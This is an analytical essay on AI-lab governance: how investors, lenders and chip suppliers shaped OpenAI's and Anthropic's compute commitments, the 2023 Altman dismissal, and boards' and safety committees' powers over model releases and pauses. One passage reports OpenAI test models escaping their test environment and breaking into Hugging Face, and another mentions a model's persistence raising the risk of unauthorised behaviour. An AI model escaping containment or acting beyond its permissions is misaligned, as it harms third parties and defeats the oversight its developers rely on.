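In spring 2025, SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not change its legal structure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October.

Under this condition, OpenAI could lose up to $20 billion in funding if it did not change how it divided profits and control. OpenAI had capped investors' profits until then, and it wanted a more conventional structure to make raising money easier. SoftBank's condition did not require OpenAI to spend less on compute, and it probably increased what OpenAI could spend by helping to remove an obstacle to later fundraising.

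Amazon agreed in 2026 to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion paid at the start and $35 billion once OpenAI met certain conditions. The companies did not name those conditions when they announced the deal, so the staged payments alone don't show whether Amazon was restraining OpenAI. A condition about profitability could restrain it, while one about using more of Amazon's chips would do the opposite.

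### Why OpenAI rented its data centres

Lenders changed OpenAI's plans more clearly than its shareholders did. OpenAI spent much of 2025 trying to build its own data centres and looking for sites across the United States. It found that it would have to pay much more than a stronger company to borrow the money, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers*, citing The Information. Lenders offered better terms when Oracle, an established software and cloud company, signed the lease.

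If a lab borrows $20 billion at 10% a year when a financially stronger company could borrow at 7%, the lab pays an extra $600 million in interest each year. Renting from the stronger company is cheaper if that company charges less than $600 million a year for taking on the risk.

OpenAI and Oracle then agreed to develop 4.5 gigawatts of capacity at several sites. The lenders had led OpenAI to rent data centres instead of owning them. The lenders wanted a tenant that could pay, and Oracle met that requirement whether or not OpenAI needed all the capacity. Oracle's shareholders took on more of the risk that OpenAI would be unable to pay.

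An investor veto over borrowing may not cover leases, so a lab that leases because its lenders are cautious could end up with a commitment that its investors have less power to block.

SoftBank's bargaining similarly changed who would own a one-gigawatt site in Milam County, Texas, but not whether the capacity would be built. OpenAI hoped to build its first data centre there, while SoftBank wanted to develop and own the site. After long negotiations, each agreed in January 2026 to invest $500 million in SB Energy, a SoftBank company that will build and run the campus, with OpenAI in charge of the design.

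### Broadcom's guarantee and notes

Broadcom, which produces Google's specialised AI chips, has helped Anthropic lease equipment that lenders might otherwise be reluctant to finance. In a $63 billion deal announced in October 2026, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic.

If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the amount still outstanding, Broadcom must pay the difference. Suppose $40 billion is outstanding and the equipment sells for $15 billion. The guarantee covers the lenders up to $29 billion, so Broadcom pays $14 billion and the lenders lose $11 billion. The lenders still have a reason to check whether Anthropic can pay, but a weaker one than they would have without the guarantee.

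Broadcom could have to pay up to about $43 billion, which gives it a reason to be careful too. Its chips may also be hard to lease to anyone else because, as Andrew Giudici of the credit rating agency KBRA points out, fewer customers can use them than can use Nvidia's. But at a hypothetical 40% margin, Broadcom would earn about $25 billion on the $63 billion of equipment. It would then expect to lose from the deal only if the chance of having to pay the full $43 billion exceeded about 59%. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thinks Broadcom needs such arrangements to compete with Nvidia, which also supports some customers' financing. The guarantee makes it easier for Anthropic to spend.

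A March 2026 agreement also lets Anthropic pay some of its rent by giving Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. The notes normally pay 9% interest. If Anthropic does not meet certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and the notes can convert into shares at 85% of the market price.

On $10 billion of notes, missing the conditions would raise yearly interest from $900 million to $1.3 billion. If the notes converted at the lower price, Broadcom would receive shares worth about $11.8 billion, and other shareholders would bear the extra $1.8 billion. Anthropic therefore has a reason to avoid leasing more than it can use, but the founders would bear only a small part of the penalty because they own little of the company.

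Even at the higher rate, Anthropic can keep the chips and pay for them with notes when weak revenue might otherwise force it to cut back. Broadcom makes the sale but may have to wait for its money, so it takes on the risk of not being paid, which the first example left out.

Anthropic told investors that going public could give it more freedom to choose its equipment and sources of finance. The flotation raised nearly twice the maximum Anthropic could borrow through Broadcom's notes. Investors who bought shares in the flotation paid in full upfront, so they cannot withhold later payments if Anthropic orders more chips than it needs.

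## How OpenAI's board has used its authority

OpenAI's investors have influenced its computing mainly by supplying or withholding money and chips. The directors, whom the nonprofit appoints, hold the right to approve a contract or dismiss the chief executive. How effectively they can use that right depends on how much they know and whether employees and partners will accept their decisions.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A board with the right to reject any compute contract has formal authority over compute, but if it approves whatever the chief executive proposes because it knows too little to judge, the chief executive has the real authority.

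### Why a board approves what it can't judge

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior, such as a board, and a subordinate, such as management, each try to find out which projects are worthwhile. A board that learns enough picks the project it likes best. Otherwise it accepts management's proposal, because management's favourite project is usually worth something to the board too, and a blind choice could be much worse. In simplified notation, the board's expected result is:

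V = qG + (1 − q)maG − k

Here q is the chance that the board learns enough to choose for itself, G is the value of the project it would choose, m is the chance that management finds a project to propose, a is the fraction of G that management's favourite project is worth to the board, and k is the cost of learning.

Suppose G is $10 billion, m is 0.9 and a is 0.6. A board with a 10% chance of being informed expects $5.9 billion before subtracting the cost of becoming informed, and management gets its way 81% of the time. Raising the board's chance to 50% increases the expected amount to $7.7 billion and reduces how often management gets its way to 45%.

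Closer scrutiny leads managers to put less effort into finding projects, because they expect the board to overrule them. If m fell from 0.9 to 0.2, the better-informed board would expect only $5.6 billion, less than it expected when it knew little. Managers may also hide information that would help the board overrule them, especially when their goals differ from the directors'.

Aghion and Tirole expect superiors to rubber-stamp more often when decisions are urgent or too numerous to examine. They also assume that management's proposals are beneficial on average. If a chief executive's favourite contracts usually lose money, an uninformed board should refuse them.

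### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman as chief executive, but he returned to the job five days later. Much of what is known about the directors' reasons comes from testimony in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Microsoft. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, alleged that they had betrayed its nonprofit mission.

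Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of the four directors. He had thought about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. At the other directors' request, he wrote a report that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". According to Newsday, another director, Helen Toner, testified that the concerns included Altman's honesty and his "resistance of board oversight". Part of the directors' complaint was therefore that they did not think they could rely on what the chief executive told them.

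The board had clear formal authority to dismiss Sam Altman. Investors had no vote, and The Information reported at the time that only directors without a financial stake could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Microsoft had agreed to invest $13 billion and, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026), had obtained a right to take part in "major decisions" that affected how it commercialised OpenAI's technology. But its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that nobody warned him about the dismissal or ever clearly explained it.

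Microsoft then offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, and hundreds said they would accept. Few other companies could have made a credible offer like this. GeekWire reports that Nadella testified that Microsoft couldn't build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, so it had diverted scarce computing from its own AI teams. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology and the right to place 20 of its own employees inside the company. OpenAI's researchers could probably have resumed much of their work at Microsoft. The nonprofit would still have controlled OpenAI, but OpenAI would have had few staff, and its main supplier of chips would have employed its former researchers.

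Employees had money at stake as well. OpenAI was arranging for investors to buy some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. An employee who stayed while most colleagues left would have owned part of a company that might not be able to build its next model. Each resignation threat therefore gave other employees a stronger reason to leave. The testimony doesn't establish how much the shares mattered compared with loyalty to Altman or anger at the board's unexplained decision.

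OpenAI's need for compute had made it dependent on outside money years earlier. Sutskever testified that the founders became convinced they would "need a big computer" when an OpenAI system beat an elite player at a video game in 2017. They began to discuss for-profit structures that could pay for one. In 2019 the nonprofit created the company that signed the contracts with Microsoft.

Sutskever joined the vote to bring Altman back, a reversal he called "a Hail Mary". He said he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI.

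Aghion and Tirole's model explains only part of this. They treat information as the key to real authority and assume that a superior can always reverse a subordinate's decision. OpenAI's directors used their right to act on reasons they found convincing, but they couldn't keep the company together afterwards. An older definition by the economist Herbert Simon, which Aghion and Tirole quote, fits better because it limits a boss's authority to the actions that workers are willing to accept.

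The directors may also have handled the dismissal badly. OpenAI later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. *OpenAI Board Reappoints Altman and Adds Three Other Directors* (Mandaro, Mascarenhas and Palazzolo) reports the company's announcement that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", that the dismissal followed a loss of trust, and that the old board had acted too quickly. The announcement came from a reconstituted board as Altman rejoined it, so it is not a neutral verdict. But the criticism about speed is plausible. If the directors had first explained their reasons to Microsoft and senior staff, they might have kept the support of both, although a warning would also have given Altman time to organise. A single case can't show whether a more careful board would have succeeded.

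Microsoft also influenced who replaced the old directors, although it had no right to appoint directors. Altman and other OpenAI insiders asked Nadella about candidates. He objected to two, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to competitors, and suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who later joined the board. Nadella testified that the board could have ignored him.

The episode probably weakened any later threat to dismiss Altman over spending. Aghion and Tirole point out that a superior who would lose a lot by reversing a decision will do so only to avoid a larger loss. If dismissing the chief executive would put $20 billion of value at risk, directors won't dismiss him over a contract that wastes $5 billion. Refusing the contract before OpenAI signs it puts much less value at risk, because researchers are unlikely to resign over one data centre.

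### How OpenAI agreed the 2025 contracts

OpenAI announced agreements with Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft within about five weeks in September and October 2025. Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, negotiated the Nvidia deal largely between themselves, online and in one-on-one meetings in London, San Francisco and Washington. Newsio (2025) reports that they used no bankers. Brockman was central to the AMD deal, and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told Fortune (2025) that his insistence on thinking big was essential to making it.

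Altman reportedly also relied on OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, and a few other executives, and made little use of outside lawyers. Bankers and lawyers who work on a deal can give directors a second account of it, but nearly everyone who knew the details of these deals worked for Altman or for the supplier. Directors may still have had good advice, since a board can hire its own advisers. Three huge agreements in five weeks also left little time to study each one, and Aghion and Tirole would expect a board to rubber-stamp deals under those conditions.

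The directors may simply have agreed with Altman. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the board and Friar had supported OpenAI's "buy everything" approach to computing. A board that shares the chief executive's optimism will approve the same contracts whether or not it understands them, so its approval is weak evidence of who had real authority.

Nobody has published the board's votes on these agreements, but testimony about smaller deals gives some idea of how the board works. Altman owned a significant stake in Reddit when OpenAI negotiated to pay the company $200 million for data. According to GeekWire, he testified that the board asked him to take part because he had the most context, and that it approved the final terms. The directors kept the final decision, but they relied on information from someone who owned part of the other company.

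Altman also testified that he withdrew from OpenAI's decisions about Helion, an energy company he has invested in. Analytics Drift reports that he had earlier vouched for Helion to the board, so the other directors had already heard his advice when he withdrew.

The same testimony covered a $10 billion compute contract with the chip company Cerebras. Altman said his stake in Cerebras was worth $3.2 million. Even if the contract had doubled the value of that stake, he would have gained only $3.2 million, which seems too little to explain the purchase. A wish to run the largest lab would be a stronger private motive, but Delaware's conflict-of-interest rules wouldn't apply to it.

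### The questions directors asked in 2026

By early 2026, OpenAI's directors had reason to re-examine its data-centre deals because its growth had fallen short of its targets. ChatGPT had missed an internal goal of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, as well as its revenue target for the year. OpenAI then missed several monthly revenue targets. In April, the Wall Street Journal reported that directors had been examining data-centre deals more closely and had questioned Altman's efforts to obtain even more computing power. Friar had told other executives that she worried about paying for future contracts if revenue didn't grow fast enough.

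OpenAI had just raised $122 billion, but some of the money was conditional, and the company expected to use it up within three years even if it met ambitious revenue targets. Friar's concern was therefore reasonable even for someone who believed in the strategy.

Altman and Friar responded in a joint statement that they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can" and called any suggestion that they were divided or pulling back "ridiculous". The statement contradicts part of the Journal's account but does not cover whether directors had asked hard questions. Friar could have favoured buying as much as OpenAI could afford while doubting how much that was. The Journal's article cited anonymous sources and did not name a contract that the board had rejected or changed.

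Earlier that month, The Information had reported that Altman kept Friar out of some important financial meetings. Outlook Business' *OpenAI IPO Tensions* describes the meetings as covering infrastructure and how to raise capital. Fortune (2026) reported that her absence from one of them was "notable and awkward" because she had attended a previous conversation on the same subject. Since August 2025 she had reported to Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, rather than directly to Altman.

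If this is accurate, it also affects the board, because directors rely on Friar, as finance chief, to estimate what the company can afford, and she can't do that well without knowing which contracts are coming. The Journal reported that she had warned directors about weak internal controls, so she did have a direct route to the board.

The makeup of the board may have helped Friar, OpenAI's finance chief. According to a Bloomberg column republished by ThePrint, directors who had joined since 2023, such as the former Salesforce co-chief executive Bret Taylor, were pressing harder for returns to investors and might push Altman towards Friar's caution. But Peers, a columnist at The Information, wrote in *OpenAI's Never-Ending Soap Opera* that Friar's own job looked vulnerable. She was still finance chief in November.

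### What happened to the spending

The Journal put OpenAI's total commitments at about $600 billion in April and about $750 billion in a later article, which Hindustan Times republished in December as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). If both figures cover the same kinds of contract, the total rose by 25% in about eight months. It might have risen further without the directors' questions, since OpenAI's spending target had reached $856 billion in July.

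The largest known change in terms came from a supplier, Nvidia. OpenAI is planning an eight-gigawatt campus in Ohio with Nvidia and SB Energy, a SoftBank company. Nvidia had proposed to guarantee up to $250 billion of the financing, but in August 2026 it cut its initial commitment to less than $120 billion, according to Patrizio (2026) in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*.

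That was less of a retreat than it sounds, because Nvidia still backed about half the campus on fairly similar terms. *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) reports that the new guarantee covers a first phase of 4.25 gigawatts. It works out at up to $28 billion per gigawatt, compared with up to $31 billion under the original plan. Nvidia also agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy.

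Splitting the project could still be valuable, as a right to cancel would be, if nobody has to pay for the other 3.75 gigawatts until the first phase is running. The split would be worth little to OpenAI if it has already promised to lease the whole campus. Either way, the reports attribute the smaller guarantee to Nvidia, not OpenAI's directors.

In August, OpenAI was also reportedly reviving plans to lease whole facilities instead of building them, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*. Chris Malone, the head of data centres, left that month after OpenAI had divided his responsibilities among other executives. OpenAI did not give up on its own designs, which include a data centre in Georgia that it designed and led, according to NDTV's *Who Is Indian-American Uday Ruddarraju?* As with its earlier Oracle deal, switching to leasing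 would not necessarily reduce OpenAI's total spending.

Wallstreet-online's *OpenAI und Anthropic ändern plötzlich ihre Strategie* reports that in September OpenAI was also looking for small sites of about 20 to 30 megawatts. A cautious board might like small contracts because the company can add them one at a time as demand grows. OpenAI also wanted them because a small site that already has electricity can start serving customers sooner. It would take 40 sites of 25 megawatts to match one gigawatt, so these deals could replace only a small part of the Ohio campus.

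On November 5, OpenAI announced commitments to the communities where it builds data centres. It repeated an earlier pledge to pay for its electricity and grid upgrades, and said it would cut power use when demand is high and stop using non-disclosure agreements with local officials. It also promised "financial assurances" to protect other electricity customers if it delays or cancels a project, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*. That promise could make it more expensive for a future board to abandon a data centre.

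OpenAI agreed that month to rent 457 megawatts of AMD-based capacity from the cloud company TensorWave for six years, ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct* reports. The first capacity should arrive in the first half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028. Friar said the same month that OpenAI would press ahead with its American data centres and was raising more money, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep*.

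A delay to an OpenAI project in Ohio or Texas would be poor evidence that directors had asked the company to wait, because local opposition could also be the cause. Opponents of data centres did well in the November elections, and OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said some of the company's projects could be delayed. The Business Times' *OpenAI announces changes to how it handles data centres* cites a count of at least 45 projects across the industry that local opposition disrupted in the second quarter of 2026.

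Investors became more cautious late in the year. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal forecast. The company had hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but cut the round to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*. OpenAI did not have to cut spending immediately, because it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September.

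OpenAI's largest compute bills are still to come. The company expects to take in $105 billion of revenue in 2027 and use up another $40 billion of cash, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). That implies total spending of about $145 billion. Even if OpenAI spent all of that on compute, it would still owe about $600 billion of its commitments over the following three years, assuming they run to the end of 2030. Directors may therefore have more effect by renegotiating contracts before those payments begin than they had by asking questions in 2026.

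### Why outsiders can't tell what the board changed

Very different boards could have produced the same $750 billion total. In the table, all the other figures are invented.

| What happened inside OpenAI | Management wanted | The board considered | OpenAI signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors refused some contracts | $900 billion | $900 billion | $750 billion |
| Directors approved everything | $750 billion | $750 billion | $750 billion |
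| Management dropped contracts it expected directors to refuse | $900 billion | $750 billion | $750 billion |
| Officers signed some contracts without the board | $750 billion | $500 billion | $750 billion |

Directors cut spending by $150 billion in the first and third cases and did not cut it in the others. The minutes would identify the first case if they recorded the refusals. Comparing OpenAI's approval limits with its list of contracts would reveal the fourth. The second and third would look identical in the minutes because the board approved every contract it saw, so distinguishing them would require management's record of which deals it abandoned and why. The British acquisition votes raised the same problem, and Aghion and Tirole warn of it when they suggest counting how often a superior overrules a subordinate.

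Changes in terms are just as hard to trace. A cancellation clause could come from a director's question, Friar's negotiating or a supplier's offer, and the final contract would read the same in each case. Drafts from before and after the board's review would help, as would the forecasts directors saw.

In January 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent its board a memo that projected a $92 billion return on the company's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. The memo became public through the Musk trial. Nobody has published an equivalent document for OpenAI's 2025 compute contracts.

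A prospectus would probably reveal how much OpenAI owes and when payments are due, as Anthropic's did, but companies don't normally list the contracts their boards turned down. Delaware law lets shareholders with a proper purpose ask to inspect board minutes, but the minutes need not become public. In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee asked Altman for documents about possible conflicts of interest. The documents could show how the board handled deals with companies he partly owns, but most of OpenAI's largest compute contracts are with other suppliers.

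## Decisions to release, delay or pause a model

No public record shows OpenAI's directors refusing a compute contract, but the chair of one committee has testified that the committee twice formally asked the company to delay a model. Decisions about releasing a model differ from spending decisions because the lab has already committed most of the money by the time a model is ready to test. If the lab holds the model back, it gives up revenue while the payments continue.

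### How long a lab can afford to wait

A lab owes its suppliers the same amount whether or not it releases a model, so those payments shouldn't affect the decision. The cost of a delay is the revenue the model would have earned, minus the expense of running it for customers. If a finished model would bring in an extra $2 billion a month and cost $0.5 billion a month to run, holding it back for three months would cost $4.5 billion. The cost is lower if the lab finds another use for the idle chips, and higher if customers switch to a rival and stay there.

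The payments do limit how long the lab can wait:

T = C / (B − R)

T is the number of months until the lab runs out of money, C is its cash, B is its monthly bills and R is its monthly revenue from existing models. A lab with $12 billion in cash, monthly bills of $4 billion and monthly revenue of $3 billion can wait a year. Signing another compute contract that costs $1 billion a month would cut that to six months. A board can therefore make a later safety decision harder by approving a contract that nobody considered a safety matter.

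Anthropic could afford to hold back a model for longer than this invented lab could, because its cash, investments and bank credit at the end of September were about twice what it had committed to pay over the following year. It could wait many months, though it might lose customers to OpenAI.

### The veto that the attorneys general secured

The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, up to halting a model's release, even when the model's risks are below the thresholds that would normally block it. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed to keep the committee inside the nonprofit. This commitment appears in OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) and in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

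OpenAI sets those thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to develop further or release. The Safety Advisory Group, a staff body, evaluates the risks and advises the company's leaders (OpenAI, 2025). The committee can overrule those leaders and stop a model that has passed every test.

When directors of OpenAI's for-profit company decide safety and security matters, they must consider only OpenAI's mission and may not weigh shareholders' money. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. An Anthropic director, by contrast, could weigh the $4.5 billion cost of a delay against the danger of a release, because the board of a public benefit corporation must balance such interests.

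That rule may be easier to satisfy than it looks. A director could argue that a long delay would harm the mission by letting a less careful rival take the lead. So the rule prevents directors from citing profit to justify a release, but probably not from citing the need to keep OpenAI ahead.

The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the information its directors regularly receive. Boards usually know less than management, and this access should narrow the gap. But the committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by two advocacy groups critical of the restructuring, found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

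Apart from Kolter, the OpenAI Foundation's directors may also have approved the contracts that make a delay expensive, because the boards of the Foundation and OpenAI's for-profit company still overlap almost completely. By September 2026, OpenAI had not named the second outside director it had promised the attorneys general. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* says the Foundation's directors largely defer to Sam Altman.

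### Whether buying chips is a safety matter

The committee's veto would matter much more to investors if it covered training runs and compute contracts. The California memorandum gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, and refers to both developing and deploying models. The separate contract that creates this right is not public, and OpenAI has not said how it interprets "safety and security", so the table gives the most likely reading of the memorandum.

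| Decision | Can the committee block it? | Does the Foundation's board have a separate veto? |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Yes, expressly | No |
| Starting or continuing a training run | Probably, as part of development | No |
| Signing a compute contract | Doubtful | No |
| Selling material assets | Only if it raises a safety issue | Yes |

The strongest evidence against a veto over compute contracts is a list elsewhere in the memorandum of six kinds of action that need the Foundation's written approval. These include a merger, a sale of material assets, a change to the company's mission and the creation of new shares that can vote for directors, but not buying or leasing chips. The people who negotiated the list evidently knew how to write a financial veto, but did not write one for compute even though OpenAI was announcing enormous contracts that same month.

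Signing a contract for several gigawatts of chips does not by itself create a dangerous model, since the same chips could serve existing customers. The contract arguably determines how powerful OpenAI's next models will be, but the committee can wait and object to the training run. The right is also meant to be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, so the committee would find it hard to claim a say over contracts if it never had one.

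Treating a contract as a safety matter would make it harder for directors to prevent overinvestment, because they could no longer consider what the contract would cost shareholders. They could refuse a profitable contract because it was dangerous, but to refuse one that was merely wasteful, they would have to argue that the waste harmed the mission.

### Models that OpenAI has held back

Kolter testified in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". The committee had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and he said management had not resisted when the committee used its authority. OpenAI has not disclosed which models were delayed or for how long. Some of the delays may have come before the restructuring, since the committee dates from 2024.

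This is stronger evidence than we have for any board's influence over a compute contract, because a named director described it under oath. But the committee asked for the delays and management agreed, so nobody knows what would happen if the committee ordered a long delay that Altman opposed.

OpenAI's best-known delays came later, and its managers announced them. In August 2026 the company said it could not rule out "critical" hacking capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra, and it paused some of the work, according to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026). It restarted its largest training run on August 28. In late September it paused training of its most advanced models again, and a week later it delayed the release of a version called GPT-6.1 Astra.

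NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the September delay to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, so political pressure may also have contributed. The committee could have influenced the decision privately, or managers could have acted early because they expected the committee to object.

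The most serious known failure at OpenAI that year happened before release. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain summarizes OpenAI's own account of the preceding weeks. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4, the models' activity crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on July 7.

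A veto over release could not have prevented this, because OpenAI had not tried to release the models. The committee might have prevented it with a veto over development, but only if someone had told it in time, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone did. The decisions that mattered were whether to stop a test and when to restart it. Staff make such decisions within hours or days, while a committee of part-time directors usually takes much longer to meet.

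Not For Private Gain also criticises how OpenAI handled Astra. The Preparedness Framework was supposed to specify the safeguards for a model with critical capabilities before OpenAI built one. Instead, OpenAI gave Astra that rating first and then began to work out the safeguards. The committee can always require more than the framework does, but without a written standard it has less to cite when it objects.

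### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's closest equivalent to the Preparedness Framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the versions in force in 2024 and 2025, the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough for Anthropic to continue. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

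The trust now receives regular safety briefings. It can ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. These rights make it harder for management to keep a problem from the trustees, but none lets the trustees refuse a training run or a release.

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL, its members when the company filed its prospectus were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Press accounts of the prospectus do not describe the committee as having the power to halt releases, which Kolter's committee has.

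Even if all seven board seats were filled, the trust's four directors could order management to hold back a model without anyone else's vote, as long as they agreed and heard about the release in time. According to NDTV Profit, the prospectus warns investors that Anthropic may delay or abandon opportunities for its public benefit, even if this reduces near-term shareholder value, so anyone who bought stock after that warning would find it hard to complain about a delay.

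Anthropic's structure relies on directors choosing to act, while OpenAI's gives the job to a specific committee. OpenAI's arrangement is also harder to change quietly, because the OpenAI Foundation must notify California's attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority.

### Mythos and the promise to pause

The longest delay that Anthropic has described was for its model Mythos. Amodei wrote in October 2026 that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The trustees reportedly encouraged a limited release, in which only selected users get access to a model. If so, the trust took part in a major release decision, whereas no one has reported that much involvement in compute contracts. But encouraging a release is different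 from approving it, and management may have wanted a limited release anyway.

Anthropic weakened its formal promises while it was holding Mythos back. Earlier versions of its policy had committed it to pause on its own if a model's capabilities outran its safeguards, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. Tech Trenches describes a later pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same.

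A pledge to slow down only if every rival agrees to do the same is much less likely to take effect than an unconditional one. If a lab has five rivals, each with an independent 70% chance of agreeing, the chance that all five agree is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The argument for the condition is that a lab that stops alone loses its lead without making the technology much safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely.

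Under the old commitment, directors and trustees could ask whether the company had met a stated condition for pausing. Now that the company has dropped that commitment, they mostly have to judge whether management's view of the risk is reasonable, which is much harder to do from outside the research teams.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would not begin pretraining its next model until January at the earliest. The company had planned to begin in November, so the delay is six weeks or more. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

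Anthropic used the time to work on alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend, and on protecting its models from theft. It moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, including some of its senior technical leaders, and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Even if the chips stay in use, the company loses the other work those employees would have done.

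Amodei presented the delay as the company's decision, and press accounts mention neither a board vote nor a request for the trust's consent. Delaware law would not have required either. Management probably made the decision and told the directors, though the board may have discussed it.

Anthropic had already disclosed the delay to investors. Tech Trenches points out that the company's October 26 prospectus said it had recently decided to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". This is a little surprising, because thezvi took the same prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. Tech Trenches also argues that nobody outside the company can check the delay, since only Anthropic knew the original date and will see the run begin. The objection is fair, although a false statement in a prospectus would expose the company to lawsuits.

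Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy it, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay. Still, it is hard to argue that they punished Anthropic for caution.

Anthropic's delay in starting pretraining will probably have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is low mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. Researchers can use the weeks to improve their methods and then apply them when pretraining starts.

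Amodei also announced that Anthropic would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making later models more capable. He wants the law to require all frontier labs to wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such a wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any person.

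| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| Waiting 14 days with every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| Waiting 14 days with every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| Waiting 60 days with every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

A 14-day wait can cause a longer delay than a six-week pause because it applies to every model, and each late model slows work on the next. All the estimates come from versions of the same model, so their agreement does not make them more reliable. They assume the labs follow the rule consistently, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

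An investor worried about overspending gains little from any of these measures, because Anthropic still owes the same amount for compute.

Anthropic also stopped general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This is closer to a real sacrifice, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But the company had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, so it already had fairly new products on sale when it paused. How much revenue it gives up depends on how long the pause lasts and what rivals release in the meantime.

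### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind and Meta keep these decisions inside the company. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, a model that reaches a dangerous level of capability needs a written safety case before general release, and internal councils review the case. Meta's 2025 framework left the decision to senior managers. It committed Meta to stop developing a model that posed a "critical" risk the company could not reduce, and not to release one that posed a "high" risk.

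At Google and Meta, the people who review a model work for the company that wants to sell it, unlike the OpenAI committee that holds a veto. But both companies have advertising revenue, so a delayed model puts less financial pressure on them than on a lab that sells little besides its models.

### What the law requires of a lab's leaders

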